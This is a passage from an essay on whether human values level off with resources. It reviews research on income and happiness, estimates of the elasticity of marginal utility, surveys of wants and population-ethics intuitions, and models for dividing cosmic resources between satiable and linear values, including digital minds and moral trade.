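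The satiation point for life evaluation ranged from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand, even though incomes were adjusted for local prices. If people everywhere had the same limited capacity to benefit from goods, these figures should be closer together. The variation suggests either that people judge their incomes against those around them or that the method works poorly where few respondents are rich. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 686 respondents had incomes above the estimated satiation point.

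### The very rich

Most surveys cannot test what happens at much higher incomes. *The Happiness of Millionaires* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues) reports, for instance, that only 0.67% of respondents in the German panel survey had incomes over $120,000.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 people from his US sample with two wealthy groups from earlier research: 2,129 millionaires from around the world and 49 people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The wealthy were also significantly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year.

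The welfare gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle- and low-income people. This is strong evidence against a plateau at middle incomes, but it is compatible with rapidly diminishing returns. If a low income is $15,000 a year and a middle income is $75,000, the first gain takes a fivefold increase in income. On a logarithmic curve, a further gain three times as large takes three more fivefold increases, which brings income to about $9 million a year. That requires about 150 times as much additional income as the first gain.

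The comparison combines separate surveys, and the wealthy groups may differ from everyone else in health, personality or occupation. Differences in wealth among the rich seem to matter little. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in seventeen countries in which wealth above $1 million hardly predicted happiness.

### Evidence from windfalls

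All these studies compare different people, and happier people may earn more because they are happier. Lotteries come closer to an experiment because chance decides who becomes rich. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players for over a decade, and the effect did not seem to fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, so Kahneman and Deaton's distinction between judging one's life and enjoying it partly holds here too.

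*Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) tested diminishing returns more directly, with an experiment that gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. Recipients in the poorer countries gained about three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones. The gain was still detectable among people with household incomes of up to $123,000.

### How economists estimate η

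Economists describe the rate at which returns diminish with the elasticity of marginal utility, η. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 10^η times as much to the poorer person. With η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to both. With η = 1, utility is logarithmic and the dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person, and with η = 1.5 it is worth 32 times as much. The usual formula for utility, where c is consumption, is

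u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

with u(c) = ln(c) when η = 1.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that reported happiness was this function of household income plus the effects of age, sex, education, marriage and employment, and found the value of η that best fitted the answers. The estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26.

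The method assumes that each step on the scale represents an equal improvement in welfare. If the step from 8 to 9 represents a larger improvement than the step from 4 to 5, reported happiness levels off faster than true welfare and the estimate of η is too high. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered their figure only to 1.24.

Economists can also infer η from the risks people take. If a coin flip would double a person's consumption on heads and cut it on tails, someone with η = 1 would accept a cut of up to 50%, someone with η = 1.26 up to 44%, and someone with η = 10 only up to 7%. Layard and colleagues note that such estimates range from about 0 for game show contestants to more than 10 for people buying insurance. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, a meta-analysis of 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova found that researchers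 tend to publish higher estimates. After correcting for this, they put the average at about 1 in economic settings and between 2 and 7 in financial ones. This wide range suggests that these choices depend not only on how useful money is to people, but also on other factors such as fear of losses and mistakes about probability.

A third method uses income taxes. It assumes that governments set tax rates so that everyone who pays gives up the same amount of utility. If a is the share of income that a person pays in tax and m is the rate on an additional dollar, this assumption implies

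η = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a).

If legislators set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, tax rates of 25% on someone's income overall and 35% on their next dollar imply η = 1.5. But legislators may have had other aims, such as winning elections, so the estimate may reflect politics as much as welfare. Groom and Maddison (2019) combined this method with several others for the United Kingdom and got a pooled estimate of 1.5.

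### What η implies about very large resources

Small differences in η decide whether welfare has a ceiling. When η is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as consumption increases. When η is greater than 1, c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero, so utility can approach 1/(η − 1) but never exceed it. Taking present consumption as 1, multiplying it by k leaves a fraction k^(−(η−1)) of the gap between present utility and the ceiling. To close a fraction p of the gap, a person therefore needs

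k = (1 − p)^(−1/(η−1))

times present consumption.

| η | Closing 50% of the gap | Closing 90% | Closing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times | 34 billion times |
| 1.26 | 14 times | 7,000 times | 50 million times |
| 1.34 | 8 times | 870 times | 760,000 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The first and third rows are the lowest and highest estimates from Layard and colleagues. The consumption needed for 99% differs between them by a factor of more than 40,000.

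These curves are bounded, but they approach their ceilings far more slowly than the bounded curve used in earlier sections. On that curve, an agent needs less than seven times as many resources to get 99% of the attainable value as to get half of it. With η = 1.26, a person needs more than three million times as much consumption to close 99% of the gap between their welfare and the ceiling as to close half of it. Each doubling of consumption closes about a sixth of the remaining gap.

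Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much. If consumption grew in proportion to energy, giving everyone alive today 50 million times their present consumption would take a few millionths of the Sun's output, although no economy on Earth could plausibly provide it. Even the consumption required with η = 1.19 would take less than 0.2% of that output. A person-affecting utilitarian who accepted any of these estimates would therefore see very little value in the resources of a second star.

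The result is less clear-cut if η is exactly 1. With 10^22 stars and the same eight billion people, the first star would provide 38% of the attainable gain over today, and reaching half of the gain would take about 22,000 stars. Reaching 90% of the gain would take 0.03% of the stars, but reaching 99% would take 44% of them. So for a fixed population, logarithmic welfare is satiable by a 90% standard, and the dispute over whether η exceeds 1 mostly concerns the last tenth of the gain.

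Surveys probably cannot settle that dispute. If η = 1.26, each doubling of income would add only about half as much welfare at $250,000 as at $15,000. Killingsworth found nearly equal slopes above and below $80,000, which does not fit this pattern and suggests a value closer to 1. Layard and colleagues studied different countries, asked about life as a whole and controlled for a larger number of personal circumstances, and any of these could explain the difference.

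A value such as 1.05 would be almost impossible to distinguish from 1, because the gain from a doubling would shrink by only 13% between those two incomes. Yet welfare has a ceiling if η = 1.05 but not if η = 1. Closing 99% of the gap between present welfare and that ceiling would take 10^40 times present consumption, more than all the reachable stars could supply for the people alive today.

### Extrapolating from today's incomes

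Incomes in these surveys mostly differ by a factor of less than a hundred, and including the very wealthy extends the range by perhaps another factor of a few thousand. Applying the same η to the output of a star assumes that the formula holds across another ten orders of magnitude. Layard and colleagues assumed that η was constant so that they could estimate it, and they excluded the 5% of people at each extreme whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances predicted. A constant η may describe only middle incomes well.

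Any scale with a highest answer also limits how much welfare people can report. A continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good" solved the problem with the yes-or-no questions because few people today are at the top, but it would fail in the same way if everyone were far happier than anyone now alive. People might instead change what they mean by "very good" as their lives improve, and their answers would then understate their gains.

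Income may matter partly because it determines a person's position relative to others. *Inequality and Social Rank* argues for a rank-based account, in which the benefit of an extra dollar depends on how a country's incomes are distributed. If people mainly enjoy being richer than their neighbours, making everyone richer will add less well-being than the surveys suggest. The economist Richard Easterlin claimed in 1974 that raising average income did not raise average well-being at all, though Stevenson and Wolfers cite later evidence that it does. Killingsworth found that a sense of control over one's life could account for 74% of the association between income and momentary feelings, and a person might gain that control without much money.

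People outside industrial economies give another reason to doubt that high welfare requires great wealth. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveys communities, many of them Indigenous, whose members have little monetary income, and finds that people in some of them are about as satisfied with their lives as people in the world's wealthiest countries. Income is therefore a poor guide to the resources a good life needs, though people who have never seen certain benefits may not know what they lack.

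All of this evidence concerns welfare per person. Even if η were 2, a total utilitarian could still use more stars to support new people, and studies of income cannot determine whether adding those people would make the world better.

The surveys also measure only what money can buy now. In 1836 Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today. A survey of his contemporaries could have shown welfare levelling off at an income far below his, and it would not have captured one of the largest improvements still to come. But antibiotics became available because people learned how to make them, and they take few resources to produce. If future improvements are similar, people could become much better off than any present curve predicts with only a small part of one star's resources.

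## What people want when resources are plentiful

People sometimes want things that would not make them happier, so evidence that welfare levels off as income rises does not show that wants level off too. Introductory economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. If that were true of everyone, no one would ever have more resources than they could find a use for.

### How much money an ideal life takes

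Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life" by having them choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world, and the chance of winning was the same for every prize. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people asked directly might think of the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take to get rich, and that a lottery avoids this problem.

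In 86% of the countries, most participants chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%, with almost 40% in Indonesia and below 20% in the United Kingdom. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence. The top prize was also more popular in countries where people accept inequality and emphasise group life, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes China as an exception. A country's level of economic development made no difference. If people always wanted a fixed multiple of what they already had, participants in richer countries should have chosen larger prizes.

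The lottery is a poor test of whether a value is satiable. The largest prize cost nothing extra, so someone whose wants level off at $10 million should still have taken the $100 billion. People who chose less may have thought that great wealth would make their lives worse by bringing danger, envy or responsibility. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming greedy, or answered as if they had been asked how much would be enough. People who chose the top prize preferred more money, but they may have placed little value on the extra billions.

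A choice between a guaranteed $10 million and a chance at $100 billion would be more informative. Someone who valued money linearly would take the gamble if the chance were better than 1 in 10,000. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 in the bank would need at least a 33% chance, and someone with the bounded curve and a saturation scale of $1 million would need at least 99.995%.

The study is better evidence that most people do not think an ideal life requires limitless wealth. Even so, the amounts participants named are large. Giving $10 million to each of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, about a thousand times the world's output in 2017.

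People might also want more once they had more. Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise in step with income. He used US surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people at every income wanted about two more of these goods than they owned. Bain and Bongiorno thought Easterlin had relied on selective subsets, so in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* they reanalysed the surveys with all 11,865 participants. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial proportion had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money.

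But someone who already owns all ten goods cannot report wanting another, so this measure would show the rich with fewer unfulfilled wants even if they wanted things not on the list, such as yachts. Bain accepts that the list is too short but replies that Easterlin's own conclusion has the same weakness. The reanalysis seems to undermine Easterlin's evidence without establishing the opposite claim. It may also be aimed at a view that few experts hold, since Bain quotes an economics journal editor who wrote that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation".

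### Wanting more than others have

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them would put them above others. Keynes thought humanity might solve the problem of absolute needs within a century, but that the desire for superiority might be insatiable because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

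Economists call a good positional if people care how much of it they have compared with others. In the survey for *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between an imaginary world where they have less of something but are ahead of everyone else and one where they have more but are behind.

In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000, with the same prices in both cases. Of the participants, 32.8% chose to earn more than others, even though they would earn a quarter less than under the other option. The share who preferred a relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people wanted the relative advantage than the absolute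 one. Hemenway suggested in Harvard Magazine that people judge visible things such as cars by comparison with what others have, but don't judge clothespins this way.

Participants who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, which suggests that the answers reflect concern about status. People who were satisfied with their income also seemed more likely to choose the relative advantage, as Keynes would have expected, since they have less need of the extra €1,000. This association was statistically significant only after Behringer and colleagues accounted for several other attitudes, so it is weak evidence that positional wants will grow as people become richer.

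Positional wants are unusual because they depend on what other people have, so growth in total resources may not satisfy them. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is easy to satisfy if nobody else has the same ambition. If the second-richest person owns one galaxy, two galaxies are more than enough. But the saturation scale rises with the rival's wealth, so two people who both want to be the richest could compete for every reachable star. At least one would still be unsatisfied, since at most one person can be the richest.

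The share of people who can achieve less extreme ambitions is also limited, and more resources cannot raise that limit. No more than two thirds of a population can have one and a half times the average income, and that many can have it only if the rest have nothing. Doubling everyone's income also doubles the average, so the limit stays the same. People can get around it by comparing themselves with fewer others or in different ways. If everyone cared only about their rank in a group of a hundred, one person in a hundred could come first, and more could if some competed at chess and others at gardening.

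A self-interested want can also be insatiable without competition from other people, as when someone wants to collect galaxies for their own sake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also describes someone who considers 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, and someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Forethought claims only that such wants are coherent, and the surveys of ideal incomes do not show how many people have them.

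### Spending when only one want levels off

Most people care about more than one thing, and their wants can level off at different rates. Economists describe one simple case with quasilinear preferences, which have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on private consumption and y is what they spend on some ideal. The function f levels off, while g is linear.

Suppose f is the bounded curve with a saturation scale of 1 unit of resources, and g(y) = 0.001y. The first unit of private consumption is then worth 632 times as much as a unit spent on the ideal. The marginal value of private consumption is e^(−x), which falls to 0.001 when x reaches ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The person does best by spending everything on themselves up to that point and every further unit on the ideal.

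| Total resources | Private consumption | Spending on the ideal | Chance of winning needed to accept double or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 93.1 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 993.1 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 999,993.1 | 50.02% |

With five units, this person gives nothing to the ideal and refuses almost every gamble, so an observer would probably conclude that their values are satiable. With a million units, they spend more than 99.999% of their resources on the ideal and gamble almost as freely as someone whose values are entirely linear. So if someone demands safer odds as they get richer, that is only provisional evidence that their values are satiable, because a weak linear concern may dominate their choices once they have even more.

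At this scale, the strength of the person's concern for the ideal hardly affects how they divide their resources. If they cared a thousand times less about the ideal, they would consume 13.8 units themselves instead of 6.9 and still spend almost all of a million units on the ideal. The value they place on the ideal need not be exactly linear in resources either. Forethought argues that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly.

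This could make very rich people much more generous, since many people have at least a weak wish to do good. Billionaires' current giving is a partial test of this. Forethought puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% real return would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal, but they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Across people in general, wealth correlates very little with the share they give, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative.

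The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that billionaires have met their private wants and have a linear concern for others. But billionaires keep much of the other 94% invested rather than consuming it. If they spent 1% of their wealth on themselves each year, that would come to $160 billion, and gifts would make up 24% of their total spending. Some may also plan to give later or leave money to charity when they die. Forethought treats the comparison as only weak evidence that greater wealth will not increase the altruistic share.

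Another explanation is that many billionaires have a linear want that isn't altruistic. Someone who reinvests everything may care about controlling a larger company or having more than a rival. Forethought warns that g could stand for a wish to see more shrines to one's own image, to have more galactic-scale art installations than a rival, or to follow a mistaken ideology. The quasilinear argument implies that a rich person's spending will go to whichever of their wants levels off most slowly, but it doesn't identify that want.

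The lottery study gives similarly mixed evidence about motives. People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, which makes sense if they had run out of private uses for it. Yet when they ranked their values, helping others mattered no more to them than to people who chose smaller prizes. Bain points out this inconsistency. Some participants may have mentioned helping others to justify choosing such a large prize.

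Differences in saving could also increase the share of resources devoted to wants that level off slowly, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn a 5% annual return, but one reinvests 90% of it and the other reinvests 10%. After a century, the first has about 50 times as much wealth as the second. Forethought notes that people with impartial and altruistic views may save more because they care about the distant future, but someone who wants to live for a million years may also save more.

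### How people judge larger populations

If a rich person spends most of their money on their ideals, it matters whether the value of further spending on those ideals levels off. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how ordinary people, nearly all American, judge populations of different sizes.

In one experiment, 789 participants imagined two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Some participants were told that everyone in both was equally happy, and others that everyone was equally unhappy. Participants had to accept that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation or running out of resources. They then rated which civilisation they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference)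 to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). Afterwards they rated similar pairs in which everyone's life was exactly neutral.

| Population sizes | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

On a linear view, the choice in the last row matters much more than the choice in the first, because the larger civilisation has nine billion extra people instead of nine thousand. On a logarithmic view, each tenfold increase would matter equally. On a bounded view, the preference for the larger happy population would weaken, and ratings would approach 4, which means no preference. The average rating fell towards 4 and then below it, so participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation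 was 1.5 million people, and common-sense utopia would have about 67,000 times as many.

The figure of 1.5 million should not be taken as the saturation scale of human morality, because participants may have been thinking about the best size for one society among many. The instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere. Several participants also mentioned crowding in their comments, even though they had accepted that overpopulation would not be a problem. Preferences in the neutral column shifted towards smaller populations at almost the same rate as in the happy column. Subtracting the neutral ratings from the happy ones, as a rough correction, leaves 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23. This suggests that participants still saw some value in billions of additional happy lives, but that a dislike of very large societies outweighed it.

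Participants also cared more about avoiding large unhappy populations than about creating large happy ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that ordinary people's views support a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. The raw ratings support this, since the preference against the larger unhappy population becomes stronger as the populations grow. But after subtracting the neutral ratings, the aversion weakens somewhat with size, from −1.61 to −1.42 to −1.16. At every size, the corrected aversion is still more than three times as strong as the corrected preference for more happy people.

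Other experiments in the series directly measured the balance between happiness and suffering. In one, participants accepted that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, but on average still thought that about 62% of people had to be happy for a population to be worth having. The most common answer was 51%. When participants judged the effect of adding a single person, they considered adding a happy person as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. Bruers (2025) observes in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* that some of these results seem contradictory and that such surveys cannot easily avoid framing effects.

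In the experiments on adding one person, few participants seemed to hold the person-affecting view that creating a happy person is neutral. Participants rated adding a happy person at 5.64 out of 7 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already contained ten billion people with neutral lives. A variable-value view fits this pattern, but so does concern for average welfare, because one happy person determines the average in an otherwise empty world but hardly affects it among ten billion.

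### Two readings of scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity is people's tendency to neglect the size of a problem when they judge how much it matters. Caviola and colleagues cite a classic 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues in which people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

Taken literally, these answers imply a value that levels off before 2,000 birds. That would not be irrational, since a person might want the species to survive, or want to be someone who helps, and 2,000 birds may be enough for either purpose. People also have limited incomes, so someone who cares a hundred times as much about 200,000 birds as about 2,000 may be unable to pay a hundred times as much.

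The other interpretation is that people do not grasp the numbers. Someone may picture one struggling bird, feel sorry for it and name a price that reflects the feeling. They then have no settled view about how 200,000 birds compare with 2,000, and the flat line shows how they answered the question rather than what they value.

The two interpretations make different predictions. If the value of helping birds levels off before 2,000, someone who learns that 2,000 birds are already safe should pay almost nothing to help the other 198,000. They should also be nearly indifferent between the offers when they see them side by side. In the original comparison, each person considered only one number, which makes its size easy to overlook.

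Related experiments show that some neglect of numbers is a mistake. In a 2006 study by Daniel Bartels that Caviola and colleagues describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. If saving more people is always better, even if each additional person adds less value, this preference can't be justified. It weakened when participants reflected, as one would expect of a mistake.

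Participants in the population experiments also struggled with the arithmetic. One choice was between 4,000 people with a happiness level of 60 out of 100 and 6,000 people with a level of 40. Total happiness is 240,000 in both cases, but only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. Most preferred the smaller, happier population. This preference was almost exactly as strong for populations in the millions or billions, which suggests that participants compared the happiness levels and paid little attention to how large the populations were.

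A variable-value view would not produce this pattern. If extra people started to matter much less at around ten billion, someone with that view would be almost indifferent between 4,000 and 6,000 people in this example and would clearly prefer the smaller population only when the numbers reached the billions. Poor arithmetic is not the whole explanation either. Participants who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly showed the same preferences, so they cared about the average even though they understood that the totals were equal.

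The evidence therefore partly supports both interpretations. People seem to care about things besides the total, and they also respond too weakly to large numbers even by their own standards. Answers that barely change with the number of birds, or with billions more people, are poor evidence that values saturate at any particular scale.

### Whether reflection would make values more linear

If scope insensitivity is partly an error, people who thought more carefully might give more weight to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues tested this with 461 participants, telling some to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". Of these participants, 248 judged unhappy populations. The other 213 compared 1,000 people at the highest happiness level, 100, with larger populations at lower levels. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely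 the larger). The table shows their average answers.

| Larger population | Total happiness compared with the smaller population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at level 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
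| 1 billion people at level 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved every average rating towards the population with more total happiness, but it did not make participants totalists. Even after thinking carefully, they rated 1,000 extremely happy people slightly better than a billion fairly happy ones. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion raised their average rating by only 0.27, hardly more than the 0.20 among those who answered quickly.

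The instructions told the reflective group not to follow their gut reaction blindly, and participants may also have taken this as a hint to change their answers. And a few minutes of thought during an online survey is very different from the reflection possible in a wealthy future, when people might have far more time and better advice.

Forethought considers it plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI would make people much more likely to adopt linear values that do not discount the future, but doubts that everyone would adopt the same ones. People today may agree about so much partly because they have done so little moral reflection, just as two people who walk ten metres in any direction from the same spot will still be close together but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

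Many people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through ethical reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that after years of reflection they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special importance, but they would probably still buy the present. Similarly, a person with satiable values could accept that a wiser version of themselves would want to fill galaxies, and see that as a reason to distrust the wiser version.

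Even if reflection and wealth made linear values common, most of those values might not be moral. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. By that estimate, if one person in a thousand were an altruist in the relevant sense, about 99% of the people competing for ever more resources would want them for non-altruistic purposes.

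William MacAskill thinks he would be much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AI systems would all tend to converge on the same moral views after reflection. If they would not, he expects his considered preferences to stay closer to present-day common sense.

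## Dividing resources between satiable and insatiable values

When people must choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble on a near-best future, either those with satiable values or those with linear values have to lose. Dividing resources is easier, because a value that levels off once it has the resources of a few stars leaves almost everything else available. One civilisation could therefore come close to fulfilling both kinds of value.

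### One agent with two hypotheses

Suppose an agent controls all R reachable stars. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that value is linear in resources, and 1 − p to the hypothesis that value follows the bounded curve with saturation scale s. It scales both so that the whole endowment is worth 1. (The bounded curve falls short of 1 by e^(−R/s), which is negligible if s is much smaller than R.) If the agent uses y stars for the satiable value and the rest for the linear one, the expected value is

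W(y) = p·(R − y)/R + (1 − p)·(1 − e^(−y/s)).

Each extra star for the satiable value costs p/R, however many stars the agent has already moved. At the margin it gains (1 − p)·e^(−y/s)/s, which shrinks as y grows. The agent does best by moving stars until the gain equals the cost:

(1 − p)·e^(−y/s)/s = p/R.

Solving for y gives

y = s·ln[(1 − p)R/(p·s)].

With 10^22 stars, a saturation scale of one star and p = 0.5, y is about 51 stars. The agent loses about 5 parts in 10^21 of the value it could have achieved if value turns out to be linear, and 1 part in 10^22 if value turns out to be satiable.

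The probabilities have little effect on the allocation because they appear inside the logarithm. An agent who gives the linear hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance sets aside about 64 stars for the satiable value, and one who gives the satiable hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance still sets aside about 37. Each tenfold change in the odds changes the allocation by only about 2.3 stars. The satiable value gets nothing only if its probability is below about 1 in 10^22.

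Simpler rules do much worse. At even odds, an agent that divided the stars in proportion to the probabilities would lose half of the linear value to gain less than one part in 10^21 of the satiable value. An agent that acted only on the more probable hypothesis could lose all of the linear value because it gave the satiable hypothesis a 51% chance of being right.

The formula assumes that the whole endowment is equally valuable on both hypotheses, and scaling the two values differently could leave the satiable one with nothing. The result also depends on how quickly the satiable value levels off. The table assumes even odds and scales the logarithmic curve so that the whole endowment is again worth 1.

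| Satiable value | Share of the stars it receives | Satiable value achieved | Linear value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, s = one star | 51 stars | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Bounded, s = one galaxy | About 24 galaxies | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Bounded, s = a tenth of the endowment | 23% | 90% | 77% |
| Logarithmic, s = one star | 2% | 92% | 98% |

In the last row, the probabilities matter much more. If the agent thinks the linear hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right, the logarithmic value gets 18% of the stars. If that chance is below about 2%, the logarithmic value gets all of them. A logarithmic value can always use more resources, so an agent confident in it has no natural point at which to stop giving it more.

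### Cornucopia

Bostrom and colleagues make a political version of this argument, which they call "cornucopia". Their basic income of $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output once output per person had doubled about six times. They think the case for such a policy would then be stronger than the case for a basic income today, which would pay far less, require governments to redistribute a larger share of output, and threaten to reduce the supply of labour. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that rate would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, the economy could double every year or even every month.

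They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone an excellent quality of life. Giving 0.1% instead of nothing would be crucial, but it might not matter much whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%. On the bounded curve, if 0.1% of the state's output is five times the saturation scale, giving that much achieves 99.3% of the possible value, and giving 1% adds only the remaining 0.7%. A state a thousand times poorer would achieve only 0.5% of the possible value by giving 0.1% of its output.

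Bostrom and colleagues conclude that encouraging higher levels of altruism may be more important today, while in a world of abundant resources the priority would be to minimise the chance that there is no altruism. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive number. For example, one rich state might be certain to give 0.1% of its resources, while another has a 50% chance of giving 10% and otherwise gives nothing. The second state gives fifty times as much on average, but if 0.1% is enough to satisfy a value fully, it achieves only half of the possible value in expectation.

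For someone with a linear value, though, a gift of 10% is still worth a hundred times as much as a gift of 0.1%.

Epsilon-magnanimity would suit many people whose satiable interests currently lose out because resources are scarce. Bostrom and colleagues add that it would be wise for powerful actors who are unsure which values are right, and that anyone with a duty to be generous, or just to "not be a complete jerk", has a reason to support it. It could come about if many actors with different values each have some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor is magnanimous. Relying on a single actor seems much riskier, since a satiable value that actor doesn't care about may get nothing. Forethought also regards concentrated power as an obstacle to good compromises, because a small group is less likely to include people with the right moral views.

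### When the claimants can multiply

A basic income is cheap in a rich world only if the number of recipients grows more slowly than the economy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers what would happen if digital minds had as strong a claim to a basic income as humans. Digital minds could copy themselves rapidly and live on very little. If everyone received the same amount, the payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If governments instead tried to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to digital minds, because the sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

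The paper argues that some of these minds would be "super-beneficiaries", which could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. It compares three policies.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because total resources would be so large. Both sides should therefore prefer C to a coin flip between A and B, which would give each side on average only about half of what it wants.

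The estimate of 90% seems reasonable even if human welfare never stops rising with resources. A share of 0.01% of 10^22 stars is 10^18 stars, or about 125 million for each person alive today. If welfare is logarithmic and consumption grows in proportion to energy, as assumed earlier, this share provides about 89% of the attainable gain over the present. If welfare levels off with no more than one solar system's resources, the share is far larger than necessary.

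Agreeing on policy C is easier than keeping to it. Humans would be vastly outnumbered, and a total utilitarian would always see some benefit in taking their share, because even one ten-thousandth of the total could support an astronomical number of super-beneficiaries. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and design their successors to want the same. It also asks whether enforcing the arrangement would be fair to the digital minds, and proposes testing this by considering whether we would accept similar rules for humans. For example, we would probably accept limits on reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes.

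### Moral trade

An agent dividing its own resources can choose any split, but when the resources belong to different people, all of them have to agree. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria, a vegetarian, wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

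Ord points out that trade has a default, the outcome if there is no deal, while a single agent who is unsure about morality has no equivalent. Nobody will freely accept a deal they consider worse than the default. If total utilitarians already own every star, people with satiable values have little to offer in exchange for even one. They would have to rely on the owners' generosity, or on the owners being unsure of their own views.

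The potential gains are very large if both sides start with some resources. Forethought imagines a society where most people would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies, giving up only one in about 20 billion.

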